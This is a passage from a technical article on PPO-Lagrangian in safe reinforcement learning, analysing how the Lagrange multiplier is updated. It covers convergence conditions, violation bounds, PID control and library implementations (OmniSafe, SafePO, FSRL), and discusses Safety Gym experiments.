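The infinite sums let both updates move as far as they need to. The finite sum of squares makes the effect of sampling noise die out. The last condition makes the multiplier change so slowly that it is effectively constant during the policy's updates, and the policy has already adapted to the current multiplier when the multiplier is updated. Step sizes of 1/k for λ and 1/k^0.6 for the policy meet these conditions, and by the 333rd update the multiplier's step size is about a tenth of the policy's. A fixed learning rate such as η = 0.01 violates the condition on squares, so the theorem does not cover PPO-Lagrangian as described in the first section's worked epoch.

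Under these conditions, and if every local minimum of the cost satisfies the limit, RCPO converges to a policy within the limit. Tessler and colleagues do not claim that this policy is the best one. Their example of a feasible point is a robot that applies no torque, and the theorem would also allow convergence to a policy that hardly moves a Safety Gym robot. Like PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO updates the policy with a discounted cost but updates the multiplier with the original constraint, so the proof further assumes that every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the original limit.

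Tessler and colleagues ran RCPO with PPO on six simulated robots, with a limit of 25% on average torque. Final torque was 15.2% on one robot and between 24% and 26.7% on the other five, three of which slightly exceeded the limit. Finite training therefore brought most of the robots close to the limit but did not produce the exact compliance that the theorem guarantees as the number of updates approaches infinity.

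None of these proofs restricts the policies before convergence. The multiplier also adjusts slowly, so many violating updates may occur before the penalty takes full effect, as Stooke and colleagues point out. Last-iterate convergence is a stronger property that would rule out endless alternation between a fast policy and a cautious one, but it too concerns only the policy finally returned. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) explicitly separates it from guarantees about the policies used during learning.

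### How much excess cost the update permits

The multiplier update itself gives a limit on excess cost that needs no assumptions about the policy. Since the update cuts λ off at zero, the new multiplier is at least as large as the uncut value:

λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + η(J_C(π_k) − d).

Rearranging gives J_C(π_k) − d ≤ (λ_{k+1} − λ_k)/η. Adding this up over all epochs cancels every multiplier except the first and the last:

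Σ_k (J_C(π_k) − d) ≤ (λ_final − λ_initial)/η.

The left side is the net excess, in which epochs below the limit offset epochs above it. The two sides are equal if the update never cuts λ off at zero. If λ rises from 0 to 2 with η = 0.01, the net excess is at most 200. With 30 episodes per epoch, that is at most 6,000 unsafe steps above the allowance. The allowance over 333 epochs is about 250,000 steps, so the cost rate can be at most about 0.0256, compared with the target of 0.025. With η = 0.001, the same rise in λ allows up to 60,000 extra unsafe steps and a cost rate of up to about 0.031.

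The bound holds for the measured costs that enter the update, whatever the policy does. But it depends on λ_final, which is unknown in advance. If the policy never learns to reduce its cost, λ keeps rising and so does the excess the bound allows. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) show that the multipliers stay below a fixed ceiling in a wireless network problem where base stations have energy budgets. They assume Slater's condition, bounded costs and a policy that is nearly optimal for the current multipliers at every update, and they analyze expected rather than sampled costs. With a step size proportional to 1/√N over N training episodes, the average net excess falls at least as fast as 1/√N. The result depends heavily on the assumption of near-optimality, which a few clipped gradient steps do not guarantee.

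Net excess differs from cumulative violation. When the robot alternates between the fast and the cautious policy, net excess returns to zero every second epoch, but cumulative violation keeps growing.

For cumulative violation, the same ratio is a lower bound. The multiplier rises only in epochs above the limit, and then by exactly η times the violation, so

Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d) ≥ (λ_final − λ_initial)/η.

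A run that has to raise λ from 0 to 2 with η = 0.01 must therefore accumulate at least 200 in measured violation, however good the policy optimizer is. A higher starting value lowers this minimum. But if λ starts at 4 and falls to 2 without reaching zero, the net excess is −200, so the agent has stayed below the constraint limit on average and has probably given up reward to do so.

Both bounds depend on plain gradient updates with a constant η. An adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which some implementations use for λ, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Under a steady excess, Adam moves λ by about η per epoch whether the excess is 1 or 35. Raising λ from 0 to 2 with η = 0.01 then takes about 200 epochs. By then the net excess is about 200 if the excess is 1 per epoch and about 7,000 if it is 35. A cap on λ also breaks the upper bound, because violations can continue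 after λ has stopped rising.

Researchers who study learning in CMDPs call the two totals weak and strong regret. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) note in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that earlier guarantees for primal-dual methods, which update the policy and λ together, covered only weak regret. Their example is a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too carefully in the next, so that the two errors cancel in the weak total. They attribute this behavior to the algorithm, which oscillates around the solution and converges only on average.

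### The multiplier as integral control

The plain multiplier update is a form of integral control because it accumulates past excesses of cost over the limit. In their training curves, Stooke and colleagues saw cost and multiplier oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, which they recognized as typical of a poorly tuned integral controller. The multiplier peaked just as cost fell back to the limit.

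A system with two variables reproduces this. Let x be the episodic cost and measure time in epochs. Without a penalty, reward learning would move the cost towards some level x_0 at a rate a. Assume also that each unit of λ lowers the cost by one unit per epoch:

x′ = a(x_0 − x) − λ,
λ′ = K(x − d).

K is the multiplier learning rate in these units. If one unit of λ lowers the cost by b per epoch, K equals bη. The system is in equilibrium when x = d and λ = λ* = a(x_0 − d). For x_0 = 125, d = 25 and a = 0.02, the required multiplier λ* is 2.

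Let e = x − d be the violation. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

e″ + ae′ + Ke = 0,

and trying a solution of the form exp(st) leads to s² + as + K = 0. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with friction a and stiffness K. If K is greater than a²/4, cost oscillates around the limit with a period of 2π/√(K − a²/4), which is close to 2π/√K when damping is light. The oscillations shrink at the rate a/2, whatever the value of K.

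Suppose cost has just reached the limit while λ is Δ below λ*. The quantity Ke² + (λ − λ*)² starts at Δ². Its rate of change is −2aKe², so it never increases, and Ke² stays at or below Δ². The overshoot e is therefore at most Δ/√K. Quadrupling the learning rate K halves both this bound and the period.

The following values use a = 0.02 and λ starting at 0, so Δ = 2. Net excess and cumulative violation are totals over an unlimited run.

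| K | Peak excess | Period in epochs | Net excess | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 74 | no oscillation | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 17 | 63 | 200 | 740 |
| 0.04 | 9 | 31 | 50 | 340 |

The slowest multiplier produces a smooth curve but by far the largest cumulative violation. After 333 epochs, the length of the Point and Car runs in the 2019 study, the policy's cost would still be about 24 above the limit. At K = 0.01, net excess is 200, consistent with the accounting bound, but oscillation raises cumulative violation to nearly four times that.

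Platt and Barr derived the general form of this equation in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), before anyone applied it to reinforcement learning. They minimized a function f(x) of many variables subject to g(x) = 0 and found the equation of a damped mass. A damping matrix, A = ∇²f + λ∇²g, replaces the number a and combines the curvature of the objective with that of the constraint. If A is positive definite and the variables stay bounded, the system loses energy and settles on the constraint. A neural network policy is not guaranteed to meet the curvature condition. When Platt and Barr used the plain method to decode a noisy signal, it oscillated without damping.

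Platt and Barr also observed that strengthening the constraint first causes oscillation, then raises its frequency and lengthens the time to convergence. The two-variable system shows the first two effects but not the third, because its rate of decay does not depend on K. A delay, however, can slow convergence in a similar way. If each policy step uses the multiplier from the previous epoch, the damping falls from a to roughly a − K. At K = 0.04 and a = 0.02, the oscillations would then grow until the floor at λ = 0 limited them. The order of the two updates within an epoch can therefore matter when the multiplier changes quickly.

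Rescaling also makes the weight on cost less sensitive to λ as λ grows. After division by 1 + λ, this weight is λ/(1 + λ), so a small increase in λ raises it by about 1/(1 + λ)² times the increase. At λ = 2, a small increase has about a ninth of the effect it has near zero. With a fixed η, the controller therefore responds more slowly as λ grows. Stooke and colleagues suggested controlling the weight directly but left the experiment to future work.

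### Adding proportional and derivative terms

A proportional term makes the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as to the accumulated one. In the two-variable system, let λ = I + P(x − d), where I is the old integral part with I′ = K(x − d). The equation for the violation becomes

e″ + (a + P)e′ + Ke = 0.

The proportional term raises the damping from a to a + P and does not change the stiffness. With K = 0.01 and P = 0.1, the peak excess falls from 17 to 10 and cumulative violation falls from 740 to about 220. The net excess is still 200, because the integral part must still rise from 0 to 2 and only violations can raise it. With the proportional term alone (I fixed at zero), the cost in this example would settle above the limit by 2/(a + P), or about 17.

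For many parameters, Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds β∇g∇gᵀ to the damping matrix of Platt and Barr, where β is the term's strength. This addition is never negative and resists only movements that change the constraint value, so the policy can still move freely along the limit to increase reward. Platt and Barr had obtained similar damping by adding a quadratic penalty (c/2)g² to the objective, which stopped the oscillations in their decoding example for values of c from 0.02 to 2. The penalty also adds a term that depends on the curvature of g and may reduce damping, and it changes the objective, whereas the proportional term changes only the multiplier.

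*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that proportional-integral control of the multiplier is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. That method's guarantees therefore also apply to PI control. The equivalence holds only when the algorithm takes a single first-order step between multiplier updates, so it does not strictly apply to PPO, which takes several steps on each batch.

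A derivative term responds to how fast cost is rising. In the two-variable system, adding D·x′ to λ turns e″ into (1 + D)e″, which is like putting a heavier weight on the spring. Cost approaches the limit more slowly, and the maximum overshoot falls to Δ/√(K(1 + D)). Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability.

The full PID update for epoch k, with e_k = J_C(π_k) − d, is

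I_k = max(0, I_{k−1} + e_k),
λ_k = max(0, K_P e_k + K_I I_k + K_D max(0, J_C(π_k) − J_C(π_{k−1}))).

Setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the ordinary update with η = K_I. The inner maximum in the last term makes the derivative part act only when cost is rising, so it does not slow a decrease.

Take a limit of 25, a stored integral of 50 and a previous cost of 40, with K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.02 and K_D = 0.01. If cost now measures 60, the integral rises to 85 and

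λ = 0.02 × 35 + 0.01 × 85 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.75.

Integral control alone would give λ = 0.85. If cost then falls to 45, the integral rises to 105, but the proportional term shrinks and the derivative term vanishes, so λ drops to 0.40 + 1.05 = 1.45. With integral control alone, λ would still rise, to 1.05. The PID multiplier therefore penalizes cost more strongly at first and starts to decrease before cost reaches the limit.

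The added terms pass noise in the cost estimate directly into λ, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed both terms with moving averages and measured the change in cost over 15 updates instead of one.

### The conflict over speed

The convergence proofs require λ to change slowly relative to the policy, but the bounds on violation are lower when λ changes quickly. Cumulative violation is at least (λ_final − λ_initial)/η, so dividing η by ten multiplies this minimum by ten. The conflict is worse if the required multiplier, λ*, moves during training, as it does when a robot becomes more skilled and its highest-reward behavior becomes more dangerous. In the two-variable system, if λ* rises steadily by ρ per epoch, integral control can match that rise only while cost stays ρ/K above the limit. If λ* rises from 0 to 2 over 333 epochs, cost stays 0.6 above the limit at K = 0.01 and 6 above it at K =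 0.001. A sudden rise in λ* instead produces a spike in cost, as in the 2017 experiments when the ant learned to run.

A very fast multiplier reacts to noise in the measured cost. If the sampling error is around 10, a learning rate of 0.1 moves λ by about 1 per epoch from noise alone, and Stooke and colleagues found lower returns at high rates. The proportional term helps because it damps oscillation without changing K_I, but their derivation assumes a smooth, noiseless system and includes no convergence proof for deep reinforcement learning. They hoped that further analysis of the dynamics might relax the requirement that the multiplier change slowly.

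Some theorists have instead changed the problem that the multiplier solves. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, used an augmented Lagrangian and proved that total violation grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of episodes, without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Their algorithm was computationally expensive. The 2024 work by Müller and colleagues is cheaper. It rewards randomness in the policy and lets the multiplier leak:

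λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d), kept between 0 and a fixed maximum.

The leak adds damping but also shifts the equilibrium, because λ stays constant only when J_C − d = τλ. At τ = 0.1 and λ = 2, cost would settle 0.2 above the limit, so τ has to shrink as the planned number of episodes grows. Both proofs apply to problems small enough to list every state and action in a table, and both algorithms build an explicit model of the environment. PPO-Lagrangian builds no model, and Safety Gym's states can't be listed because they are continuous.

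## How public implementations set and update the multiplier

The calculations in the previous section mostly assume a plain gradient update with a constant learning rate. Most people who run PPO-Lagrangian use a library's update instead of writing their own, and the libraries differ in starting value, optimizer and even control law. Their code shows exactly how λ responds to a given series of costs, but not how the policy then responds, so a difference in code is not evidence of a difference in final cost or return.

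### Settings in the published code

OmniSafe has two multiplier classes: an ordinary one that updates λ by gradient steps, and a PID one that follows the method of Stooke and colleagues. Both files carry copyright dates of 2022–2023. SafePO documents a single multiplier class. Zuxin Liu and Zijian Guo maintain a third library, FSRL (Fast Safe Reinforcement Learning), whose README cites a 2023 paper. The table compares these implementations with the 2019 Safety Gym paper. A dash means the paper, class or documentation page gives no value, and "configuration" means the value comes from a settings file or from the user.

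| Setting | 2019 paper | OmniSafe | OmniSafe PID | SafePO | FSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting λ | — | configuration | configuration | 0.001 | 0 |
| Learning rate or gains | — | configuration | configuration | 0.035 | 0.05, 0.0005, 0.1 |
| Update rule | — | any PyTorch optimizer | PID, smoothed | Adam | PID, unsmoothed |
| Form of λ | — | direct, cut off at 0 | direct, cut off at 0 | — | direct, cut off at 0 |
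| Upper bound | — | none by default | configuration | — | none |
| Cost limit | 25 | configuration | configuration | 25 | 10 |
| Steps per epoch | 30,000 or 60,000 | 20,000 in the tutorial | — | — | — |
| Order | — | λ first | — | λ first | λ first |

Ray and colleagues give only two of the eight settings, so anyone repeating the study has to take the other six from OpenAI's code repository. SourcePulse's third-party summary, *safety-starter-agents*, lists that repository as archived.

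OmniSafe's ordinary multiplier class requires a starting value, a learning rate, a cost limit and the name of an optimizer, as OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* page shows. Only the upper bound is optional, and by default there is none. An author who reports using "the OmniSafe defaults" is therefore referring to a preset configuration file, whose contents may change between versions.

FSRL sets defaults in several places. The agent class has a default cost limit of 10, while the underlying policy class has an infinite one. A flag in the training script replaces the general defaults with task-specific ones. If a user builds the policy class directly without setting a limit, the first update gives λ = 0, as in unconstrained PPO, but the second subtracts infinity from infinity to find the change in violation, which makes λ undefined.

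### Plain gradient or Adam

OmniSafe's tutorial describes a plain gradient update for λ, but the code performs one only if the configuration selects it. Adam, which SafePO uses "for a smooth update", changes λ differently than a plain gradient update does.

Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. Write e for the excess J_C − d. With the usual settings, each epoch computes

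m ← 0.9m + 0.1e,
v ← 0.999v + 0.001e²,
λ ← λ + η m̂ / √v̂,

where the hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. If e has the same positive value in every epoch, m̂ equals e and √v̂ equals e too, so λ rises by η whatever the size of the violation. From SafePO's starting value of 0.001, at its rate of 0.035, λ needs 29 epochs to reach 1. At 20,000 steps an epoch that is 580,000 steps. A plain gradient step at the same rate, with an excess of 35, adds 1.225 at once.

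SafePO's documentation gives an example with an episodic cost of 50 and a limit of 25. Adam's first step always has the size of the learning rate η, so λ rises from 0.001 to 0.036. After division by 1 + λ, cost has a weight of about 3% in the combined advantage. Plain gradient descent would raise λ to 0.876 and the weight to 47%.

Adam is not always slower than the plain gradient, but it can respond slowly both to a large violation at the start and to a small one later. Suppose cost exceeds the limit by 35 for the first 29 epochs and by 1 from then on. Adam's average of squared gradients spans about a thousand epochs, three times the length of a Point or Car run in the 2019 study, so the early violations keep √v̂ large. At epoch 300 it is still about 10, and Adam moves λ by only 0.0034 per epoch, while the plain gradient moves it by 0.035.

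Because Adam averages gradients, λ responds late when the violation changes sign. If cost exceeds the limit by 35 for the same 29 epochs, λ reaches 1.016. If cost then drops to 5 below the limit, a plain gradient step would lower λ at the next update. Under Adam, the averaged gradient m stays positive for another 19 epochs, and λ climbs to about 1.24 while the policy is already within the limit. This adds to the overshoot that integral control already produces.

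The delay can also make λ rise too late. OmniSafe's class clips λ at zero after the optimizer's step, but this leaves Adam's averages unchanged. If the robot has averaged a cost of 5 for many epochs, 20 below the limit, λ is zero and m is close to −20. When the robot learns to move faster and its cost jumps to 60, m takes five epochs to turn positive. λ stays at zero for the first four, while the cost is 35 above the limit.

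### Cut-off, softplus and caps

OmniSafe and FSRL store λ itself and set it to zero whenever an update would make it negative. A common alternative is to store an unrestricted number u and compute

λ = log(1 + exp(u)),

the softplus function, which is positive for every u. The slope of λ with respect to u is 1 − exp(−λ). At λ = 1 the slope is 0.63, and at λ = 0.001 it is about 0.001, so a given change in u hardly moves a small multiplier.

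How much the small slope slows λ depends on which variable appears in the loss. If the loss is −u(J_C − d), a plain gradient step adds ηe to u, so λ changes by about ηe times the slope. If the loss is −λ(J_C − d), the chain rule also multiplies the step in u by the slope, so λ changes by about ηe times the slope squared. At λ = 0.001, the second version changes λ about a million times less than a direct update would. The following times assume a learning rate of 0.035 and a steady excess of 35.

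| How the code stores and updates λ | Epochs from 0.001 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Direct, plain gradient | 1 |
| Direct, Adam | 29 |
| Softplus, plain gradient, loss in u | 7 |
| Softplus, Adam, loss in u | 213 |
| Softplus, plain gradient, loss in λ | about 820 |

The 2019 Point and Car runs lasted about 333 epochs, so the last version would never have applied a noticeable penalty in them. All five rows have the same starting value and learning rate, the two numbers a paper is most likely to report. Softplus slows the growth of λ far less when λ starts high. From λ = 1, the first step of the last version adds about 0.55, a little under half of what the direct update adds.

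A softplus multiplier also recovers slowly after a safe period. Suppose λ is 1 and cost then stays 20 below the limit for 50 epochs. With the loss in u and a plain gradient, u falls by 0.7 per epoch, or 35 in total. λ is practically zero after about ten epochs, but u keeps falling. If cost then jumps to 35 above the limit, u takes 29 epochs to climb back to its old value. A direct multiplier clipped at zero would reach 1.225 after one update.

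An upper bound on λ limits how strongly cost can count. OmniSafe's PID class has a maximum penalty but ignores it if the user turns on either of two normalization options. One of these options caps λ at 1 instead. Combined with division by 1 + λ, this cap means that cost never gets more than half the weight. Training then continues to favour any action with a positive reward advantage that exceeds its cost advantage, however long the violation lasts.

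Some differences in code are harmless. One published build of OmniSafe's ordinary class raises any starting λ below 0.00001 to 0.00001, while another allows zero. When the code stores λ directly, the gradient does not depend on λ, so a multiplier that starts at zero moves away from zero as fast as it would from any other starting value.

### PID control under the same name

FSRL's README describes its PPOLagrangian algorithm as PPO with a PID Lagrangian. The default gains are K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.0005 and K_D = 0.1. With these defaults, the update code applies a different control law from the one in SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian.

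The two differ most at the start. FSRL's controller begins with a stored violation of zero, so it treats the whole of the first violation as a sudden rise. For an excess of 35, which under the default limit means a cost of 45, the first update gives

λ = 0.05 × 35 + 0.0005 × 35 + 0.1 × 35 = 5.27.

If the excess is still 35 at the second update, the derivative term drops to zero and λ falls to 1.79. After rescaling, cost has a weight of 84% in the first policy update and 64% in the second. With SafePO's settings and the same excess, the weights would be about 3% and 7%.

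Later in training, FSRL's small integral gain matters more. Suppose λ must reach 2 to stop the policy's cost from rising. If the integral is empty, the proportional term reaches 2 only when the cost exceeds its limit by 40. The integral term gradually replaces the proportional term, but supplies the full 2 only after the violations have added up to 2 / 0.0005 = 4,000. If cost adjusted instantly to the multiplier, the excess would shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every 100 updates. At the default gains, FSRL's controller therefore reacts strongly to a new violation but is slow to remove a lasting one. Whether λ ever has to be this high depends on the task.

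OmniSafe's PID class raises λ less at first because it smooths the violation and the cost before using them. With FSRL's gains, smoothing factors of 0.95 and a starting value of zero, the same cost of 45 would give a first λ of 0.33 instead of 5.27. The code computes λ afresh from the proportional, integral and derivative terms, but its comment describes adding those terms to the previous λ. An implementation that followed the comment would integrate the violation twice, so a constant violation would make λ grow with the square of time.

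### How often the update runs and what cost it receives

The effect of a per-epoch learning rate depends on the length of the epoch. At a rate of 0.035 and a steady violation, Adam raises λ by 1.75 per million steps with epochs of 20,000 steps, by 1.17 with 30,000, and by 0.58 with the 60,000 that Ray and colleagues used for Doggo. Plain gradient updates slow in the same proportion. Longer epochs also reduce the noise in J_C by averaging over more episodes. If single-episode costs have a standard deviation of 50, the average has a standard error of about 11 with 20 episodes and 6.5 with 60.

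The average cost used to update the multiplier may include episodes from earlier epochs. OmniSafe reads J_C from its logger, which has a configurable averaging window. The tutorial describes this window only for reward. If it also applies to cost, a 100-episode window would cover five epochs of 20 episodes each. After a jump in episode cost from 25 to 60, the multiplier update would use 32 in the first epoch, 39 in the second, and 60 only in the fifth.

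The units of the constraint value also affect how fast λ grows. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* documents an implementation of RCPO, the algorithm of Tessler and colleagues, on top of a standard PPO library. The implementation averages the constraint value over time steps instead of summing it over the episode. In Safety Gym, this would turn an excess of 35 per episode into 0.035 per step. With a plain gradient update and a learning rate of 0.035, λ would then rise by 0.0012 per epoch and take more than 800 epochs to reach 1. With Adam, it would take 29 epochs under either convention, because Adam divides out the scale of the gradient.

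In the blog post's code, a comment gives the update as λ + η(C − α), where C is the average constraint value and α is the limit, but the next line subtracts a variable called constraint_lambda instead of α. If that variable holds the multiplier, λ follows the average of C and the limit has no effect on it. The printed fragment doesn't rule out that the variable holds the limit, in which case only its name is wrong.

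OmniSafe's code, FSRL and SafePO's example all update λ before the policy, so none of them has the one-epoch delay that weakens damping.

### What a paper has to report

The label "PPO-Lagrangian" with a cost limit of 25 does not identify a method that someone else could run. Adding the starting value and the learning rate is not enough either, since those two numbers are compatible with anything from 1 epoch to about 820 in the softplus comparison. To fix the path of λ for a given series of costs, a paper has to state

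- how the code stores λ, its starting value and any bounds;
- the optimizer with its own settings, or all PID gains and smoothing factors;
- the cost limit, and whether J_C is a total per episode or an average per step;
- how many steps and episodes go into each update, and over what window J_C is averaged;
- whether λ or the policy comes first, and whether the code divides by 1 + λ.

The list of settings also includes the policy's learning rate and the number of passes over each batch, because the theory depends on how fast λ changes relative to the policy. In the blog post's implementation, λ has a higher learning rate than the policy, contrary to the condition in Tessler and colleagues' proof. A library's name can replace the list only if it comes with the version and configuration file.

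*OmniSafe* (2023), which introduced the library of that name, reports that its developers tested the algorithms in Safety Gym and on a set of velocity tasks and found the results consistent with the original papers. Such tests do not establish that the multipliers in two implementations behave alike, because the implementations can end at the same average cost and return after very different violations during training.

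Results for rival algorithms may also depend on implementation. FSRL's README states that CPO, which failed to meet the limit in the 2019 study, performs well on safety in most tasks with FSRL's implementation and suitable hyperparameters. It adds that many papers may have reported failures because they used the earlier code, but it gives no figures. If the claim holds, part of PPO-Lagrangian's lead over CPO comes from one implementation of CPO rather than from the algorithm itself.

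A comparison between libraries cannot isolate the effect of the multiplier, because the libraries differ in other ways too. SafePO normalizes observations, which its developers found consistently better, while SourcePulse's summary says OpenAI's agents do not. The libraries also differ in how they normalize and clip advantages in the policy loss. OmniSafe's *Case Study* attributes PPO-Lagrangian's oscillations to the difficulty of choosing the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. The code makes that explanation plausible, but testing it requires runs that change only those two settings.

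Publishing λ and J_C for every update would answer many of these questions with little extra work, and OmniSafe already logs the multiplier. When λ is stored directly and is away from its bounds, a plain gradient step changes it in proportion to the amount by which J_C exceeds the cost limit, while Adam's first step equals the learning rate regardless of that amount. A reader with both curves could often tell which rule was used, even if the paper does not name it.

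## Experiments that vary the multiplier's learning rate, starting value and scale

Stooke and colleagues tested the effects of the multiplier's learning rate (K_I) and the scale of the rewards by changing them and leaving the rest of the code alone. The multiplier's starting value has had less attention, and much of the advice about it is based on reasoning instead of experiments.

### Sweeps of the learning rate

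Stooke and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian in four Safety Gym environments, varying the multiplier's learning rate, K_I, over several orders of magnitude. They ran each sweep with the ordinary update (K_P = 0), a gradient step on the multiplier λ cut off at zero, and again with proportional gains K_P of 0.25 and 1. They ran each setting four times and scored the runs by final return and cumulative violation. In every run, they divided the combined objective by 1 + λ.

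| Environment | Cost limit | Permitted share of unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 2.5% |
| CarButton1 | 50 | 5% |
| DoggoGoal2 | 50 | 5% |
| DoggoButton1 | 200 | 20% |

Three of these limits are looser than the 25 that Ray and colleagues used, and the one for DoggoButton1 is eight times as high. They still constrain the robots, because unconstrained PPO exceeded all of them by a wide margin.

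With the ordinary update, cost oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly in most Safety Gym environments. Raising K_I, which speeds up the multiplier, made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, in agreement with the two-variable model of cost and multiplier. But large values of K_I also lowered the return, so adjusting K_I alone means accepting either large violations or a poorer final policy.

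The proportional term made K_I much easier to choose. On DoggoGoal2, it reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and return stayed relatively high for K_I below 0.1, so both results were acceptable across three orders of magnitude. Some settings with a proportional term combined high return with low cumulative violation to a degree that no value of K_I achieved alone. In all four environments, the term reduced cumulative violation when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated the multiplier and the proportional term no longer gave a clear advantage.

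Stooke and colleagues also tried cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 on DoggoButton1, with K_I = 0.01. A proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits, so the effect does not depend on the very loose limit of 200.

Stooke and colleagues had an interest in the result, since PID control was their own proposal, and they tuned its gains by hand. The comparison is still fairer than most, because the baseline got the same sweep of K_I as the new method. Their claim to a new state of the art over the 2019 benchmark is harder to judge. PPO-Lagrangian earned no return on Doggo in the 2019 study. Stooke and colleagues got good returns on the same robot, but with looser limits, a policy network with memory, and 104 parallel copies of the environment. Their results show that Doggo can learn its tasks with a learned multiplier, but not which of these changes made the difference.

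### Oscillating cost and an oscillating multiplier

To study why a fast multiplier lowers the return, Stooke and colleagues compared the ordinary update at K_I = 0.001 and K_I = 0.1 with a proportional-integral controller at K_I = 0.001. They ran each on DoggoButton1 for 40 million steps with a cost limit of 200. The faster ordinary update removed the oscillations in cost, but the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes of 0 and 1. The proportional-integral controller removed most of the oscillations and kept the weight fairly steady.

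Noise explains at least part of the jumping. Each epoch had 13,312 steps and so contained the ends of about 13 episodes. If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 50, the average over 13 has a standard error of about 14. At K_I = 0.1, an error of that size moves λ by 1.4 in one epoch, enough to take the weight on cost from 0.5 to 0.71, or down to zero. At K_I = 0.001 it moves λ by 0.014. (The paper's settings include a cost scaling of 1/10. If this applies to the controller's input as well, all these movements are ten times smaller.)

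Stooke and colleagues suggest that a steady weight lets the agent learn about reward in every epoch, while a fluctuating one does not. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the gradients stayed the same from one epoch to the next, alternating between weights of 0 and 1 would have the same average effect on the policy as a constant weight of 0.5. The loss of reward must therefore come from how the policy changes as the weight alternates, for example when eight passes over a batch with all the weight on cost undo behavior that earned reward.

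The cut-off at zero may also lower the return. Suppose λ is 0.5, K_I is 0.1 and the measured cost is 20 below the limit. Without the cut-off, the update would give λ = −1.5, but the code stores 0 and so discards 1.5, which corresponds to 15 units of permitted cost. If this happens often, average cost ends below the limit and the robot earns less return than it safely could. One could test the two explanations by imposing artificial swings on λ while holding the average weight fixed, but the paper reports no such experiment.

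Other researchers associate high learning rates with more oscillation. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that an oscillating λ disturbed the learning curves and that raising λ's learning rate could degrade performance dramatically. They advise keeping it far below the policy's learning rate. Part of the disagreement comes from treating oscillation in cost and oscillation in λ as the same thing. In the experiments of Stooke and colleagues, a higher K_I made cost smoother but λ rougher.

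The rest may come from delays. In the two-variable model, oscillations under the plain update always die out, however large K is. Now suppose the multiplier responds to a running average of the excess that lags by T epochs. The equation for the oscillation becomes

Ts³ + (1 + aT)s² + as + K = 0,

and its solutions grow over time if K exceeds a² + a/T. Here a is the damping rate, as before. For a = 0.02 and T = 9, the threshold is about 0.0026.

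SafePO updates λ with Adam, which has such a lag, of about nine epochs. Adam's effective K is the learning rate η divided by the root-mean-square excess, so it falls as the oscillations grow. Small oscillations therefore grow and large ones shrink, until they settle where the effective K equals 0.0026. Their amplitude is then about 540η, so the cost swings by about 19 in either direction at SafePO's learning rate of 0.035, and by about 2 at a rate of 0.0035. A higher learning rate should therefore produce larger cost swings under Adam, the opposite of its effect under the plain update.

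This prediction comes from a model with two variables and no noise. Neither Stooke and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared optimizers, and Zhang and colleagues describe their multiplier update as a plain gradient step. However, that update uses the predictions of a cost critic trained on stored experience, much of it from older policies, which could also delay the multiplier's response.

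Even the experiments of Stooke and colleagues had some delay. Each copy of the environment advanced 128 steps per epoch, so a 1,000-step episode spanned about eight epochs and its total cost reflected eight successive policies. Some of the jumping at K_I = 0.1 may therefore be instability rather than noise.

Lowering the multiplier's learning rate does not always reduce oscillation in training. It may well help if λ itself is jumping, or if the code uses Adam. If λ follows a plain gradient update and cost rises and falls in long, slow waves, a lower rate will make the waves longer and higher, and adding a proportional term is the better remedy.

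### The derivative term

A proportional term reacts only once cost has changed relative to the limit, whereas a derivative term can raise λ while cost is still climbing towards the limit. On DoggoButton1, adding the derivative term removed the overshoot from both the integral and the proportional-integral controllers. It also slowed the rise of cost below the limit, which Stooke and colleagues consider useful where people monitor a system during training, because it gives them time to intervene.

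They tested the same effect by raising the limit mid-training, after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. A higher limit makes λ fall, and cost then rises towards the new limit. With the derivative term, cost rose more gradually and overshot less. The test resembles what happens when a robot suddenly becomes more skilled and its cost jumps, although in that case the change comes from the policy rather than the designer.

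There is less evidence for the derivative term than for the proportional term. The sweeps over K_I varied K_P but not K_D, so they do not show how wide a range of derivative gains works.

### The starting value

A high starting value protects the robot early in training, before the multiplier can respond to violations, but it may also make the robot so cautious that it avoids its goal. A low starting value lets the robot explore but delays safe behavior. If λ has to reach 2 under the plain update, starting at 1 instead of 0 halves the minimum cumulative violation needed to get there.

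With the plain update, a multiplier that starts too high takes longer to correct than one that starts too low. Episodic cost in Safety Gym can be as much as 975 above a limit of 25 but at most 25 below it, so at η = 0.01, λ can rise by up to 9.75 in one epoch but fall by no more than 0.25. A multiplier that starts at 5 when 2 would be enough takes at least 12 epochs to come down, even if the robot incurs no cost. From 1,000 it takes almost 4,000 epochs, twelve times the length of the Point and Car runs in the 2019 study. Adam removes most of this asymmetry because its step size hardly depends on how far the cost is from the limit.

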